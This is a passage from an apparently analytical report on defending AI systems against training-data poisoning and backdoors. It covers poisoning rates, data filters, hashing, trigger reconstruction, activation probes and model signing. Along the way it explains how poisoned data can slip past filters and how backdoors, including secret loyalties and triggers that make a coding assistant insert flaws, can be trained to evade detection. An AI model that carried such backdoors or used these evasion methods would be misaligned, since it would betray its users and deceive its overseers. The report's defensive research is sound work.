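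Less specific changes to a model may be less likely to survive further training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted short texts that favored one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these texts made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favored company in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean examples reduced the gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. Smaller models kept more of the bias.

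Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text would reach a training set if an attacker posted it in public comment sections. They inserted the text into saved web pages to avoid spamming real sites. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived a standard series of quality filters. Together, these rates give an attacker a 0.13% chance of getting text into the training set through a page picked at random. To get 250 documents in, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

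This estimate is probably too low because the poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the final dataset and would have to try about 6.5 million pages.

The rule that only the number of poisoned examples matters has at least one clear exception. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data that gave them a hidden bias in favor of a person, country or religion. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both sets were 40% poisoned, so the percentage determined the outcome. The difference may depend on what the model has to learn. A rare trigger string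 appears only in the poisoned data, so clean text does nothing to counteract it, whereas clean answers do counteract a slight bias in ordinary answers. Neither paper tests this guess.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) sets the poison as a share of tokens in its experiments and measures the damage on clean text, not triggered behavior, so it doesn't settle the matter.

### The claim about DeepSeek R1

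Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. The best-known claim of a real case concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous specialist in getting around models' safety rules, had put text in public code repositories. In February 2025, Figueroa and Pliny (2025) claimed in *Poison in the Pipeline* that DeepSeek had trained on this text and that users could then bypass the model's restrictions.

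Banerjee and Aarne treat the case as established and as proof that such attacks "are already happening in the wild". But the only source they cite is that post, which was co-written by the person who claims to have carried out the attack. DeepSeek has released the model's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can't check whether the data included the text.

The DeepSeek result may instead have come from web search. A few days earlier, Pliny had announced a similar success against Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, that attack used the model's search tool to fetch instructions that Pliny had placed on the web months before. The model read them while answering, so the attack didn't require any change to its training. The two kinds of attack can look alike, and telling them apart would require repeating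 the DeepSeek test with web search switched off. Because the trick could still work without poisoned training data, the result should ideally be compared with that of a model that never trained on the planted text. Poisoning is plausible because a backdoor seems to need few documents, but the public evidence for it in this case is weak.

### Hashes recorded at collection

Checking each downloaded image against a hash in the published list can stop split-view poisoning completely. At the 500 megabytes a second assumed earlier, one processor could hash 2.9 million images of 100 kilobytes each in about ten minutes. Downloading them takes much longer. Carlini and colleagues saw some people download a dataset of 12 million images in a few hours and others take several weeks.

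But a website can also change an image's hash for harmless reasons, by compressing the image again, resizing it or replacing it with a sharper version. Carlini and colleagues measured how often hashes changed in Conceptual Captions, a list of 3.3 million images for which they still had the original files from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes.

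If nearly all of those changes were harmless, which is consistent with the researchers finding no attack, the false alarm rate was about 62%. A developer who rejected every mismatch would keep a third of the original dataset. Hash checks produce almost no false alarms on files the defender stores, but a changed file on someone else's website is poor evidence of an attack.

A perceptual hash, which changes little or not at all when someone resizes or compresses an image, would reject fewer harmless images. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original image's, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider perceptual hashing a real defense.

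The researchers got much better results by combining two signs. In their search for past attacks on Conceptual Captions, they looked for domains that had both changed their images and apparently changed hands since the list came out. Among domains that hosted more than ten of the images, only three met both conditions. One belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement, and the other two domains' registrations had merely lapsed for a while. All three were false alarms, but a person can investigate three domains in an afternoon. This method would miss an attacker who broke into a website instead of buying its domain, or who bought only domains that each hosted a few images.

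The publisher also has to compute each hash when it collects the image. COYO-700M, another list of captioned images, took nearly a year to compile. On the day of its release, at least 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000 in total. If the publisher had waited until release day to compute the hashes, it could have hashed an attacker's images as if they were the originals.

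Only some publishers have adopted hashes. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six of the datasets began to include hashes, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. Three similar datasets published later had no hashes. Even when a dataset has hashes, people may not check them. Two older collections of faces had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

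### Signed records of changes

Once the data is in the developer's own storage, the signed ledger that NSA and its partners recommend can protect it from tampering. In a typical design, each entry contains the hash of the one before it. An intruder who changes an old entry therefore breaks the chain from that point on and can't repair it without the signing key.

Developers often make harmless changes themselves, such as cropping, flipping or resizing images to get more variety out of them. Under the joint guidance, each altered version becomes a new entry with a note of the change, so a legitimate edit never shows up as an unexplained mismatch. If the check before a training run fails, the agencies want the developer to stop the run and search the whole database for modifications.

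The record can't show whether data was already poisoned when it arrived. But if someone later discovers that a website or contractor supplied bad data, the record helps the developer work out which documents came from that source and which models trained on them. Without it, the developer may have to throw away far more. Developers also sometimes have to delete old data, which is awkward with a record that doesn't allow deletion. The agencies mention this conflict only briefly.

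### Checking the source

Text crawled from the open web has no original to hash, so developers judge it by its source instead. NSA and its partners recommend that organizations without the resources to vet web-crawled data not use it for now.

Judging text by its website works poorly for comment sections, because a planted comment sits on the same page as a legitimate article and most pipelines accept or reject the whole page. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before the page is converted to plain text, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Removing comments would close this route almost entirely, but it would also remove a lot of genuine conversation, which developers may want for a conversational model. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating new user-written text as riskier. They did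 not test any of these measures, and since new comments are normal on a busy site, the last one would presumably flag a lot of harmless text.

The agencies' suggestion to trust an item only if it appears on many separate sites has a similar problem. It works against someone who controls a few domains, but someone who can post automatically in 190,000 comment sections can make an item appear on enough sites to pass the check.

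Wikipedia can help protect its snapshots without a trusted source by giving volunteers time to reverse malicious edits. Carlini and colleagues calculated that waiting a day instead of five minutes before including an edit in a snapshot would raise the share of malicious edits already reversed from 50% to 90%. Taking snapshots of articles in random order over 24 hours would also protect about 90% of them, provided the attacker didn't keep restoring the bad edit. Neither measure helps against an edit that looks correct to human readers.

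### Statistical filters

Developers already filter web text heavily, but mostly to remove junk. The quality filters that Graf and colleagues tested could hardly distinguish poisoned pages from others. They removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, but also 92.8% of the same kind of pages with their natural comments, so they were discarding comment pages in general.

Filters meant to detect poisoned data can do very well against obvious examples. Draganov and colleagues tested two filters. One compares how often each word appears with its frequency in a reference dataset. The other uses a language model to look for suspicious themes in a sample of the data and then judge each example. The table shows how the filters performed with no information about the attack. "Phantom Transfer" is the researchers' own attack, and its range covers four versions.

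| Poison | Filter | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An odd trigger word in the text | Word frequency | 100% | 0% |
| An odd trigger word in the text | Language model | 100% | 6% |
| Phantom Transfer | Word frequency | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| Phantom Transfer | Language model | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |

Against Phantom Transfer, both filters were useless. The language model flagged a smaller share of the poisoned data than of comparable clean data.

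To make the poisoned data, the researchers told one model to love a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions very briefly. They then deleted every answer with a recognizable reference to that subject. The remaining data looked like a set of short answers, such as "A software intermediary" for a question about what an API is. Models trained on it still picked up the preference, even when they came from a different company than the model that wrote the answers. Nobody has established how the data transmits the preference. The researchers suspect that it contains subtle wording patterns that many models associate with the same subject.

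This test used an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defense works and prepares for it. Before releasing the data, the researchers had a language model check every answer three times and dropped any that seemed even slightly suspicious. The defender's filter then used the same language model, which gave the attacker an advantage that a real attacker might not have. Other results suggest that the poison would be hard to detect even without this advantage. When the researchers told the filter exactly what the attack was and which subject it promoted, its detection rate was still only 1.4% to 5.8%. A classifier trained on real examples of the poison stopped only one of four attacks.

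Rewriting the data worked somewhat better than filtering it. When GPT-4.1 was trained on the data that favored Catholicism, with a random tenth of the examples removed as a control, it named Catholicism as its favorite in 64% of answers. The figure was 66% with the fully informed filter and 44% when another model paraphrased every answer. Graf and colleagues found a similar limit when a model rewrote web text. The rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims, presumably because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

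Phantom Transfer's weakness is that it needs a large share of the data to be poisoned. The main experiments used fully poisoned datasets, and the version with a trigger used half-poisoned ones. A contractor who supplies most of a fine-tuning set could poison that much, but a stranger posting on the web would struggle to. Limiting how much of a dataset comes from any one supplier may therefore protect against this attack better than reading the examples.

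Fine-tuning data from crowds of contributors is also hard to filter. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes poisoned examples that are meant to make a model leak confidential training data but are written to look normal and on-topic. The researchers tested three anomaly detectors and a language model judge in various configurations, and most configurations flagged none of the poisoned examples.

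A more promising approach is to look for what poisoned examples have in common. To have an effect, they usually have to push the model in the same direction, which may leave a shared pattern even if each one looks innocent. *TraceGuard* (2026) applies this idea to captioned images and adjusts how much it removes without being given the amount of poison. It suppressed a variety of attacks in tests on 19 configurations, and kept considerably more clean data than some competing filters. The paper lists false alarms on unpoisoned collections and attackers who adapt to the filter as important limits.

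Even an imperfect filter makes poisoning harder. If an attacker needs 250 documents in the final set and a filter catches a share *d* of them, the attacker has to get 250/(1 − *d*) documents to the filter. At a detection rate of 95%, that is 5,000 documents, and an attacker who posts comments would need 3.8 million pages instead of 190,000. At a detection rate of 5%, the number of documents rises only from 250 to 263.

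### Why a random audit misses the poison

A developer might hope to do without a filter by having people read a random sample of the data. Suppose there are 250 poisoned documents in a billion, so that the share *p* is 0.00000025. The chance that a sample of *n* documents contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A sample of 10,000 documents has about a 0.25% chance of including a poisoned one. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 12 million. At one minute per document, reading them would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 100 people. The readers would also have to recognize a poisoned document, which might look like ordinary web garbage.

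Random audits are still useful for finding widespread problems. If 0.1% of a dataset is poisoned, a sample of 10,000 documents will contain about ten bad ones, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in 20,000. Random audits fail when an attack needs only a near-constant number of poisoned documents, because those documents make up a smaller share of the dataset as it grows.

Running the filter from the earlier base-rate example on all one billion documents would avoid the sampling problem, but only 237 or 238 of the about 10 million documents it flagged would be poisoned. Deleting them all would remove about 1% of the data, far less than the two-thirds that strict hashing would have removed from Conceptual Captions.

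### When the check has to be fast

When a developer trains a large model from scratch, there is usually enough time to check the data. Collecting the data takes months, and training may take months more. A filter that handles 1,000 documents a second would need about 12 days to check a billion documents, and 100 copies of it would finish in under three hours. A language model that takes one second per document could also finish in about 12 days with 1,000 copies, though this would be expensive. The check has to finish before the model trains on the data, but a week's delay does little harm. Missing the poison does much more harm, because the developer may have to train the model again from scratch.

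Spam filters, fraud detectors and recommendation systems, however, often retrain continuously on new data because last month's data quickly goes out of date. If a model retrains every hour and its data check takes a day, 24 new versions may learn from a poisoned item and make decisions before the check flags it. NSA and its partners say that developers should repeat their verification every time new data or user feedback enters a model, which means every hour for a model that retrains hourly.

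The operator can also hold new data back until the check has finished, which turns a slow periodic check into an inline one but means the model learns everything later. A day's delay may barely affect a recommendation system, while a fraud detector could miss a whole day of a new scam. A fast automatic check is most useful where delay does the most harm, and there the operator may have to accept a cruder filter than a developer who has months to check the data.

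Continuous training also lets an attacker add poisoned documents slowly. Suppose 10 of the million documents a day in the earlier example are poisoned. Without a filter, the stream would deliver 250 poisoned documents in 25 days. A filter that detects 95% of them would stretch this to 500 days, and by then later clean data might have worn the backdoor away. Souly and colleagues saw this happen slowly in their experiments, but they did not test so few poisoned documents spread over so long a period. The poisoned documents would not stand out on any single day, since they make up only 0.001% of the batch. To notice them, an operator would have to compare suspicious items across weeks and by source, which is only possible if the signed record still shows where each one came from.

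## Searching a trained model for a backdoor

If a model learned a backdoor before its developer signed it, the signature will still be valid and the hashes will still match. To find the backdoor, a tester has to study how the model behaves or what happens inside it.

### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker's interests. Sabotage is easier to detect because developers measure performance anyway, and the damage appears in ordinary use. A model made worse at arithmetic, for example, gives more wrong answers to all users. If someone adds random noise to the weights, the model's error rises suddenly, and developers can see the rise by comparing it with the values they record during training.

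A backdoor can stay dormant through every test, whereas a model with a political bias shows it whenever someone raises the subject, so a tester can find the bias by asking repeatedly. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant with a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company. The developer's tests might include the first trigger but probably not the second. Even with both present, the assistant would insert security flaws rarely enough that their rate stayed within the normal range for AI-written code.

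The greatest concern in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is secret loyalties, where a model looks for ways to help the attacker without needing a trigger. The paper considers current models unable to scheme like this, but it reports that simple versions already exist in open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and evade tests that look only at outputs.

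Testers have three main methods, which differ a good deal in what they require:

| Method | Input | Output | What the tester must already know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Prompts and a way to score the answers | A score to compare with the last version's | What good and bad answers look like |
| Trigger reconstruction | The model's weights and a few ordinary prompts | A list of likely triggers | Roughly what kind of harm to look for |
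| Activation classifier | The numbers the model computes while reading a prompt | A suspicion score for each prompt | Examples of the bad behavior, or a good substitute for them |

### Fixed test sets

A behavioral regression test gives a model the same prompts after each update and compares its scores with the previous version's. Banerjee and Aarne recommend running these tests automatically on every saved version, from the end of pretraining through the later stages, and keeping the results in signed records.

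The tests are fairly quick. At two seconds per answer, 10,000 prompts take 5.6 hours on one copy of the model, or a little over three minutes on 100 copies. If the model normally gets 80% of the answers right, chance moves the score by only about 0.4 percentage points, so a drop of two points is a strong sign of sabotage or a training mistake.

Random tests are much less likely to find a backdoor, for the same reason that a random audit of training data misses rare poison. If one in a million inputs contains the trigger, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of hitting it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about three million tests, or 69 days on one copy of the model. Even then, a test that hits the trigger exposes the backdoor only if the output is scored as bad, and a subtle flaw in a computer program may well pass.

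One in a million also overstates the tester's chances. Researchers often use the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars as a trigger, and some models read this as five tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^22 possible strings of that length, so random testing has practically no chance of finding the trigger.

If 10,000 prompts drawn at random from normal use all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such prompts cause a failure. At that rate, an assistant with as many users as McKinsey's Lilli could still fail up to 150 times a month. The limit also applies only to normal use, and an attacker who knows the trigger can send it at any time.

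### Working backward to the trigger

A tester can search for the trigger instead of waiting to hit it by chance. Trigger inversion, the older form of this search, looks for a pattern that pushes the model toward the same output whatever else the input contains. This is manageable for an image classifier with ten possible outputs, but a language model can write almost anything, so there are far more outputs and triggers to try.

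IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a program called TrojAI in 2020 to develop detectors for backdoors. Competing teams submitted detectors, which the evaluators ran on hidden collections of clean and poisoned models. In the program's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that the teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model at all. It is fast and works best on small models, provided the tester has other models to compare them with, but it gets worse as models grow. Trigger inversion needs much more computing, but it was arguably the most successful approach, especially in the later rounds with larger models. (An attacker can also put a backdoor in a model's computation graph, the list of operations it performs,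 which calls for other checks.)

False alarms were a persistent problem. A clean model can learn a bad shortcut on its own, such as treating grass as a sign of a cow because the cows in its training pictures stood on grass. The report calls these shortcuts "natural trojans". They can set off a detector even though nobody planted them, but they are still real weaknesses that an attacker may be able to exploit.

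Detectors also overfit the models they were trained on. Many worked on new model architectures but were very sensitive to changes in training settings, such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. The attacker chooses those settings, and the defender often doesn't know them.

Detectors can also do worse when a backdoor works less reliably. In one language-model round, the best detectors from four teams had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on a test set where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was roughly equivalent to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors typically lowered the AUROC by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker who can send the trigger several times may not need it to work every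 time.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft published a scanner for language models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It narrows the search by getting the model to recite the data that poisoned it:

1. The tester gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. Repeating this with 510 different settings for choosing words produces a varied set of outputs. Poisoned models often recite poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
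2. Software looks for fragments that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. The scanner places each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts, scores the model's reaction and keeps the ten most suspicious fragments.
4. It tries those ten on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its answers drastically.

The score in the third step combines three signs. For a fragment *x*, it is the average over the test prompts of

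γ*A* + δ*E* + ζ*D*.

Here *A* measures how much the fragment influences the model's processing of the rest of the prompt, *E* is the model's uncertainty about what to write next, and *D* is the log-probability of the answer it would normally give. A trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, becomes more certain of what to write next, and becomes less likely to give its usual answer. Fragments with the lowest scores are therefore the most suspicious. The other symbols are weights the tester chooses, and *E* includes penalties for fragments that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.

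The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger, but Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that it also needs no knowledge of the harmful behavior is a little too strong. They used different weights in the formula for the two kinds of backdoor they tested, and the last step checks either for nearly identical answers or for insecure code. To find a backdoor that made a model recommend a certain supplier, a tester would probably have to write a new scoring rule.

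The scanner requires no training, only running the model. If each of the 510 outputs takes ten seconds, the first step would take 85 minutes on one copy of the model. Scoring 1,000 fragments on three prompts each would add 50 minutes if each run takes one second. In Microsoft's comparison, a rival scanner whose running time grows with the model's vocabulary did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest models.

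The tests covered 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Microsoft had poisoned 45 of them and downloaded the other two. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models that answered the trigger with a fixed hateful sentence, and 5 of the 6 that responded with insecure code. In one of those five, the scanner found a fragment that did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the amount of insecure code.

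None of the 13 clean models set off an alarm, but with so few models tested, the scanner's actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. Even if the rate were 1%, and one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, the scanner would raise about 11 false alarms for every correct one.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorized the poison. In the fixed-sentence tests, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorize it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for similar recitation in a model they had backdoored themselves and found only weak evidence. A model with 250 poisoned documents in its pretraining data may recite even less, but Microsoft tested only backdoors added by fine-tuning.

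A tester can set off a backdoor without knowing its exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful behavior, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

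Triggers defined by meaning instead of fixed words are harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model to describe its own trigger, so each suspected model needs additional training.

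Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits of the scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model that a company offers only as an online service. It works best on backdoors with a fixed output, and it may miss others, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends it as one defense among several.

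### Reading the model's activations

A third approach detects when someone uses the trigger, without first identifying what the trigger is. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A classifier can learn to recognize activations that come before the harmful behavior.

The simplest kind is a linear probe. The tester collects activations from prompts that set off the backdoor and from prompts that don't, averages each group, and subtracts the second average from the first to get a direction, *w*. For a new prompt with activations *h*, the probe computes *w* · *h* and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. In a model with seven billion parameters, this takes around 4,000 multiplications, compared with roughly seven billion for the model to process one token. The probe can therefore check every prompt before the model answers,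 with no noticeable delay.

Anthropic drew attention to the method in 2024 by showing that probes could detect when its "sleeper agents" were about to misbehave. These were models it had trained with deliberate backdoors that survived ordinary safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the reported AUROC above 99%, even for probes trained on general pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger. It also warns that the result may not carry over to other families of models, or to a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade a known probe.

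Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such probes need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender normally doesn't have. Training the probe on the general contrasting texts removes the need for these prompts during training. But without them, the defender still can't measure the probe's detection rate on the model being checked or know whether the threshold is right.

The TrojAI evaluators later trained probes on 40 language models with known triggers and fixed responses. Using the best-performing layer for each backdoor, they found a mean AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Choosing the best layer after testing inflates these scores slightly, although in nearly all cases performance leveled off after the fourth layer.

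The evaluators also checked whether the probes were just detecting the trigger's last word. When they added that word to the clean prompts, probes at the model's input did no better than chance, but probes a few layers later still worked. So the later probes were detecting something the model had computed from the whole trigger.

Detection depended heavily on how the attacker had trained the backdoor. The mean AUROC was 0.998 when the harmful response came directly after the trigger in the training examples, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. An attacker who knows this can choose the second method to make the backdoor harder to detect.

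*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined the internal activations of models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. It broke the activations down into simpler features, some of which separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so turning off whatever a probe responds to may leave the backdoor working.

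### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues use activations to search for a backdoor before release, without any examples of the trigger or the harm. The tester fine-tunes a presumably clean public model on around 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect model's. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the public model learns to imitate only the suspect's normal processing. The tester then gives both models a wide range of prompts and looks for subjects on which they still differ.

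One of the test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers ran 518 groups of ten prompts, and the Harry Potter group scored about six standard deviations above the average, even though none of its prompts met the exact condition. A tester who saw that group near the top of the ranking would know to investigate Harry Potter as a possible trigger. Across eight backdoored models, the rankings scored 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect order, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings.

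This method suits triggers that have a meaning, where Microsoft's scanner is probably weakest. It does little to locate an arbitrary string, because the string has no related subjects that would also stand out. The researchers placed a few of the 518 groups close to the triggers, so the results look somewhat better than they would on an independent collection. Each audit also requires a short fine-tuning run and a person to interpret the ranking.

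They also trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to resemble the clean model internally. They argue that an attacker can't hide this way without sacrificing the backdoor, but one version still worked 48% of the time even though the telltale group dropped from first place to 31st, where someone reading only the top ten would miss it. The backdoor also activated on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, so hiding from one method could make it easier to find with another.

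### Planted backdoors and unknown ones

All of these detection rates come from models that the researchers knew to be poisoned. The TrojAI competition came closer to real conditions than most tests because the teams couldn't see the models in the hidden collections. But the evaluators had made those backdoors by methods they knew, and the program did not cover models above seven billion parameters. Haselhorst and colleagues tested models of seven to nine billion parameters, but the most capable models are much larger.

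Nobody can calculate a detection rate for unknown backdoors, since that would require knowing how many there are. A working trigger found by a scan is strong evidence of a backdoor, because the tester can try it and see what the model does. If the scan finds nothing, the model may be clean, or it may have a kind of backdoor that the scanner's designers didn't anticipate.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested two Chinese models that might censor political subjects, a behavior the researchers had not planted. The signal was much weaker than for the planted backdoors. With Qwen2.5, the group of politically sensitive questions about China stood out clearly, but with DeepSeek it was within the normal range on one measure and barely above it on the other. Even a clear difference would not show that anyone had installed the behavior deliberately, because ordinary further training of a base model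 can also change how it handles such questions.

### Which checks can run during an incident

If the model file still matches its signed manifest after an intrusion, there is no new reason to search it for a backdoor, unless the intruder could have reached the training data or training system before the developer signed the model.

An operator can run a fixed test set during an incident, since it takes only minutes with enough copies of the model. The test can confirm serious damage to the model's performance, but a pass shouldn't reassure anyone about backdoors. An activation probe can screen every prompt as it arrives if the operator has already trained it and measured its false alarm rate. At 500,000 prompts a month, a rate of 0.1% would mean 500 false alarms.

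Trigger reconstruction and comparison with a clean model are best run before an organization releases a model or installs one from outside. They may take hours, and someone has to examine the results. If an intrusion casts doubt on a new model, the operator can keep it out of service while the scans run and use a version from before the intrusion. Returning to that version is also safer than trying to repair the model if a scan finds signs of a backdoor, because complete removal is an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues.

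## Verifying model files before they are loaded

Restoring a model from before an intrusion helps only if nobody has altered that copy too. A model file may pass through a training cluster, a public hub, a company's own storage and a server's disk before it reaches a GPU (the kind of processor that runs most large models), and an intruder in any of these places could replace it. A hash comparison can detect the replacement, but not a backdoor that the model learned in training. The files are very large, so hashing them takes time, and an intruder may also reach the keys or the program that does the checking.

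### From publisher to GPU

Publishers can sign models under a common standard, the OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, formalized in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature that covers all of a model's files, including its weights, its configuration and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A model reaches the GPU in six steps:

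1. The publisher's tool computes the hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest.
3. The publisher uploads the model and puts the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.
4. The user downloads both.
5. The user's tool checks the signature, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list.
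6. If everything matches, the user's software loads the model onto the GPU.

In the fifth step, the user has to state whose signature to expect, because anyone can sign a model. Several accounts on Hugging Face offer Meta's Llama models, but only one is Meta's. In OpenSSF's interview *Signing the Future* (July 2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group's AI work, says that others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions to show that users can't rely on a familiar name. Those researchers could sign their versions, and the signatures would be valid but would carry the researchers' identities instead of Meta's.

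OMS works with ordinary long-lived keys, but OpenSSF recommends "keyless" signing through Sigstore, an open-source signing system. Keyless signing still uses a key, but the publisher doesn't have to keep it. The signer, a person or program, first proves its identity through an account with a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, a certificate authority then issues a certificate tied to that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a log that allows additions but no deletions, where the publisher can look for signatures it did not make.

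Signing can also protect checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by altering a checkpoint, so that training resumed from it produced a less accurate model. A signature on the final model would not have revealed this, since the damage was already in the weights. Verifying the checkpoint's signature each time training resumed could have revealed it, provided the saboteurs could not sign checkpoints themselves.

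### Who signs and who checks

The chip company NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, is the other early adopter. Kaggle's upload software signs each model, and its servers then verify the signature. Hubs can also display a badge on models they have verified, but users who rely on the badge instead of verifying the signature themselves are trusting that nobody has broken into the hub.

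Signing at upload also doesn't protect against changes made to the model before then. If an intruder altered the model on the developer's computer the day before, the upload software would sign the altered version. Signing immediately after training leaves an intruder less time to alter the model.

Far less has happened on the user's side. As of July 2026, Maruseac still described automatic checking in PyTorch and similar frameworks, which load most models, as a future possibility. He also listed Ollama, a popular program for downloading and running models, among the tools that could add it. Until these tools check files automatically, users mostly have to run a separate command. Experience with datasets is not encouraging, since most of the download scripts that Carlini and colleagues examined did not check the hashes they were given. OpenSSF has not published a count of verified downloads.

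### How long it takes to hash a model

A signature takes almost no time to check, because it covers only the manifest. Nearly all the time goes into reading and hashing the files. If a program does both at once, the time for a file of size *S* is roughly

*S* / min(reading speed, hashing speed).

At 2 gigabytes a second, a 100-gigabyte model takes 50 seconds to check. Published measurements vary widely around that figure. Early instructions for Sigstore's signing tool include times for a 14-gigabyte model, and Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, timed a different checking program on files of up to a gibibyte (1.07 gigabytes). The last column scales both sets of results up to 100 gigabytes, a size not tested in either source.

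| Program and machine | Measured | Speed | Time for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore, parallel hashing, 48 virtual processors | 14 GB in 1.8 s | 7.8 GB/s | 13 seconds |
| Sigstore, tree method, 48 virtual processors | 14 GB in 11.8 s | 1.2 GB/s | 84 seconds |
| Modelstamp | 1.07 GB in 3.3 s | 0.32 GB/s | 5 minutes |
| Sigstore, either method, 2 virtual processors | 14 GB in about 2 min | 0.11 GB/s | 15 minutes |

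Sigstore's figures come from a single run. The larger machine had 200 gigabytes of memory, so the model was probably still in memory from the signing test just before, and verification may not have had to read it from disk. The smaller machine had only 4 gigabytes and must have read the file again, so its slow result may be due to the disk as much as the processor. Modelstamp's times are medians of three runs on files the computer had already read. Verifying a file that had to be read from a slow disk would take longer in all four cases.

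Sigstore's parallel method splits the files into one-gigabyte pieces and hashes many at once, which made it more than six times as fast as the tree method on the same machine. Even a five-minute check may be acceptable for a server that starts once a month. The delay is a bigger problem when an operator wants to restore a trusted model quickly during an incident, or when a service adds servers whenever traffic rises. In those cases the operator can save time by hashing the file as it loads. If the disk delivers 2 gigabytes a second and the processors can keep up, a 100-gigabyte file loads in 50 seconds with or without the check, compared with 100 seconds if the file is read once to hash it and again to load it.

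### Hashing on the GPU

A GPU can hash a large file quickly because it runs thousands of small computations at once. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a program that hashes a model's weights once they are in the GPU's memory. Each thread hashes an 8-kilobyte block, and the GPU combines the results in a Merkle tree. On six models, the fastest arrangement was 11 to 269 times as fast as a CPU (an ordinary processor).

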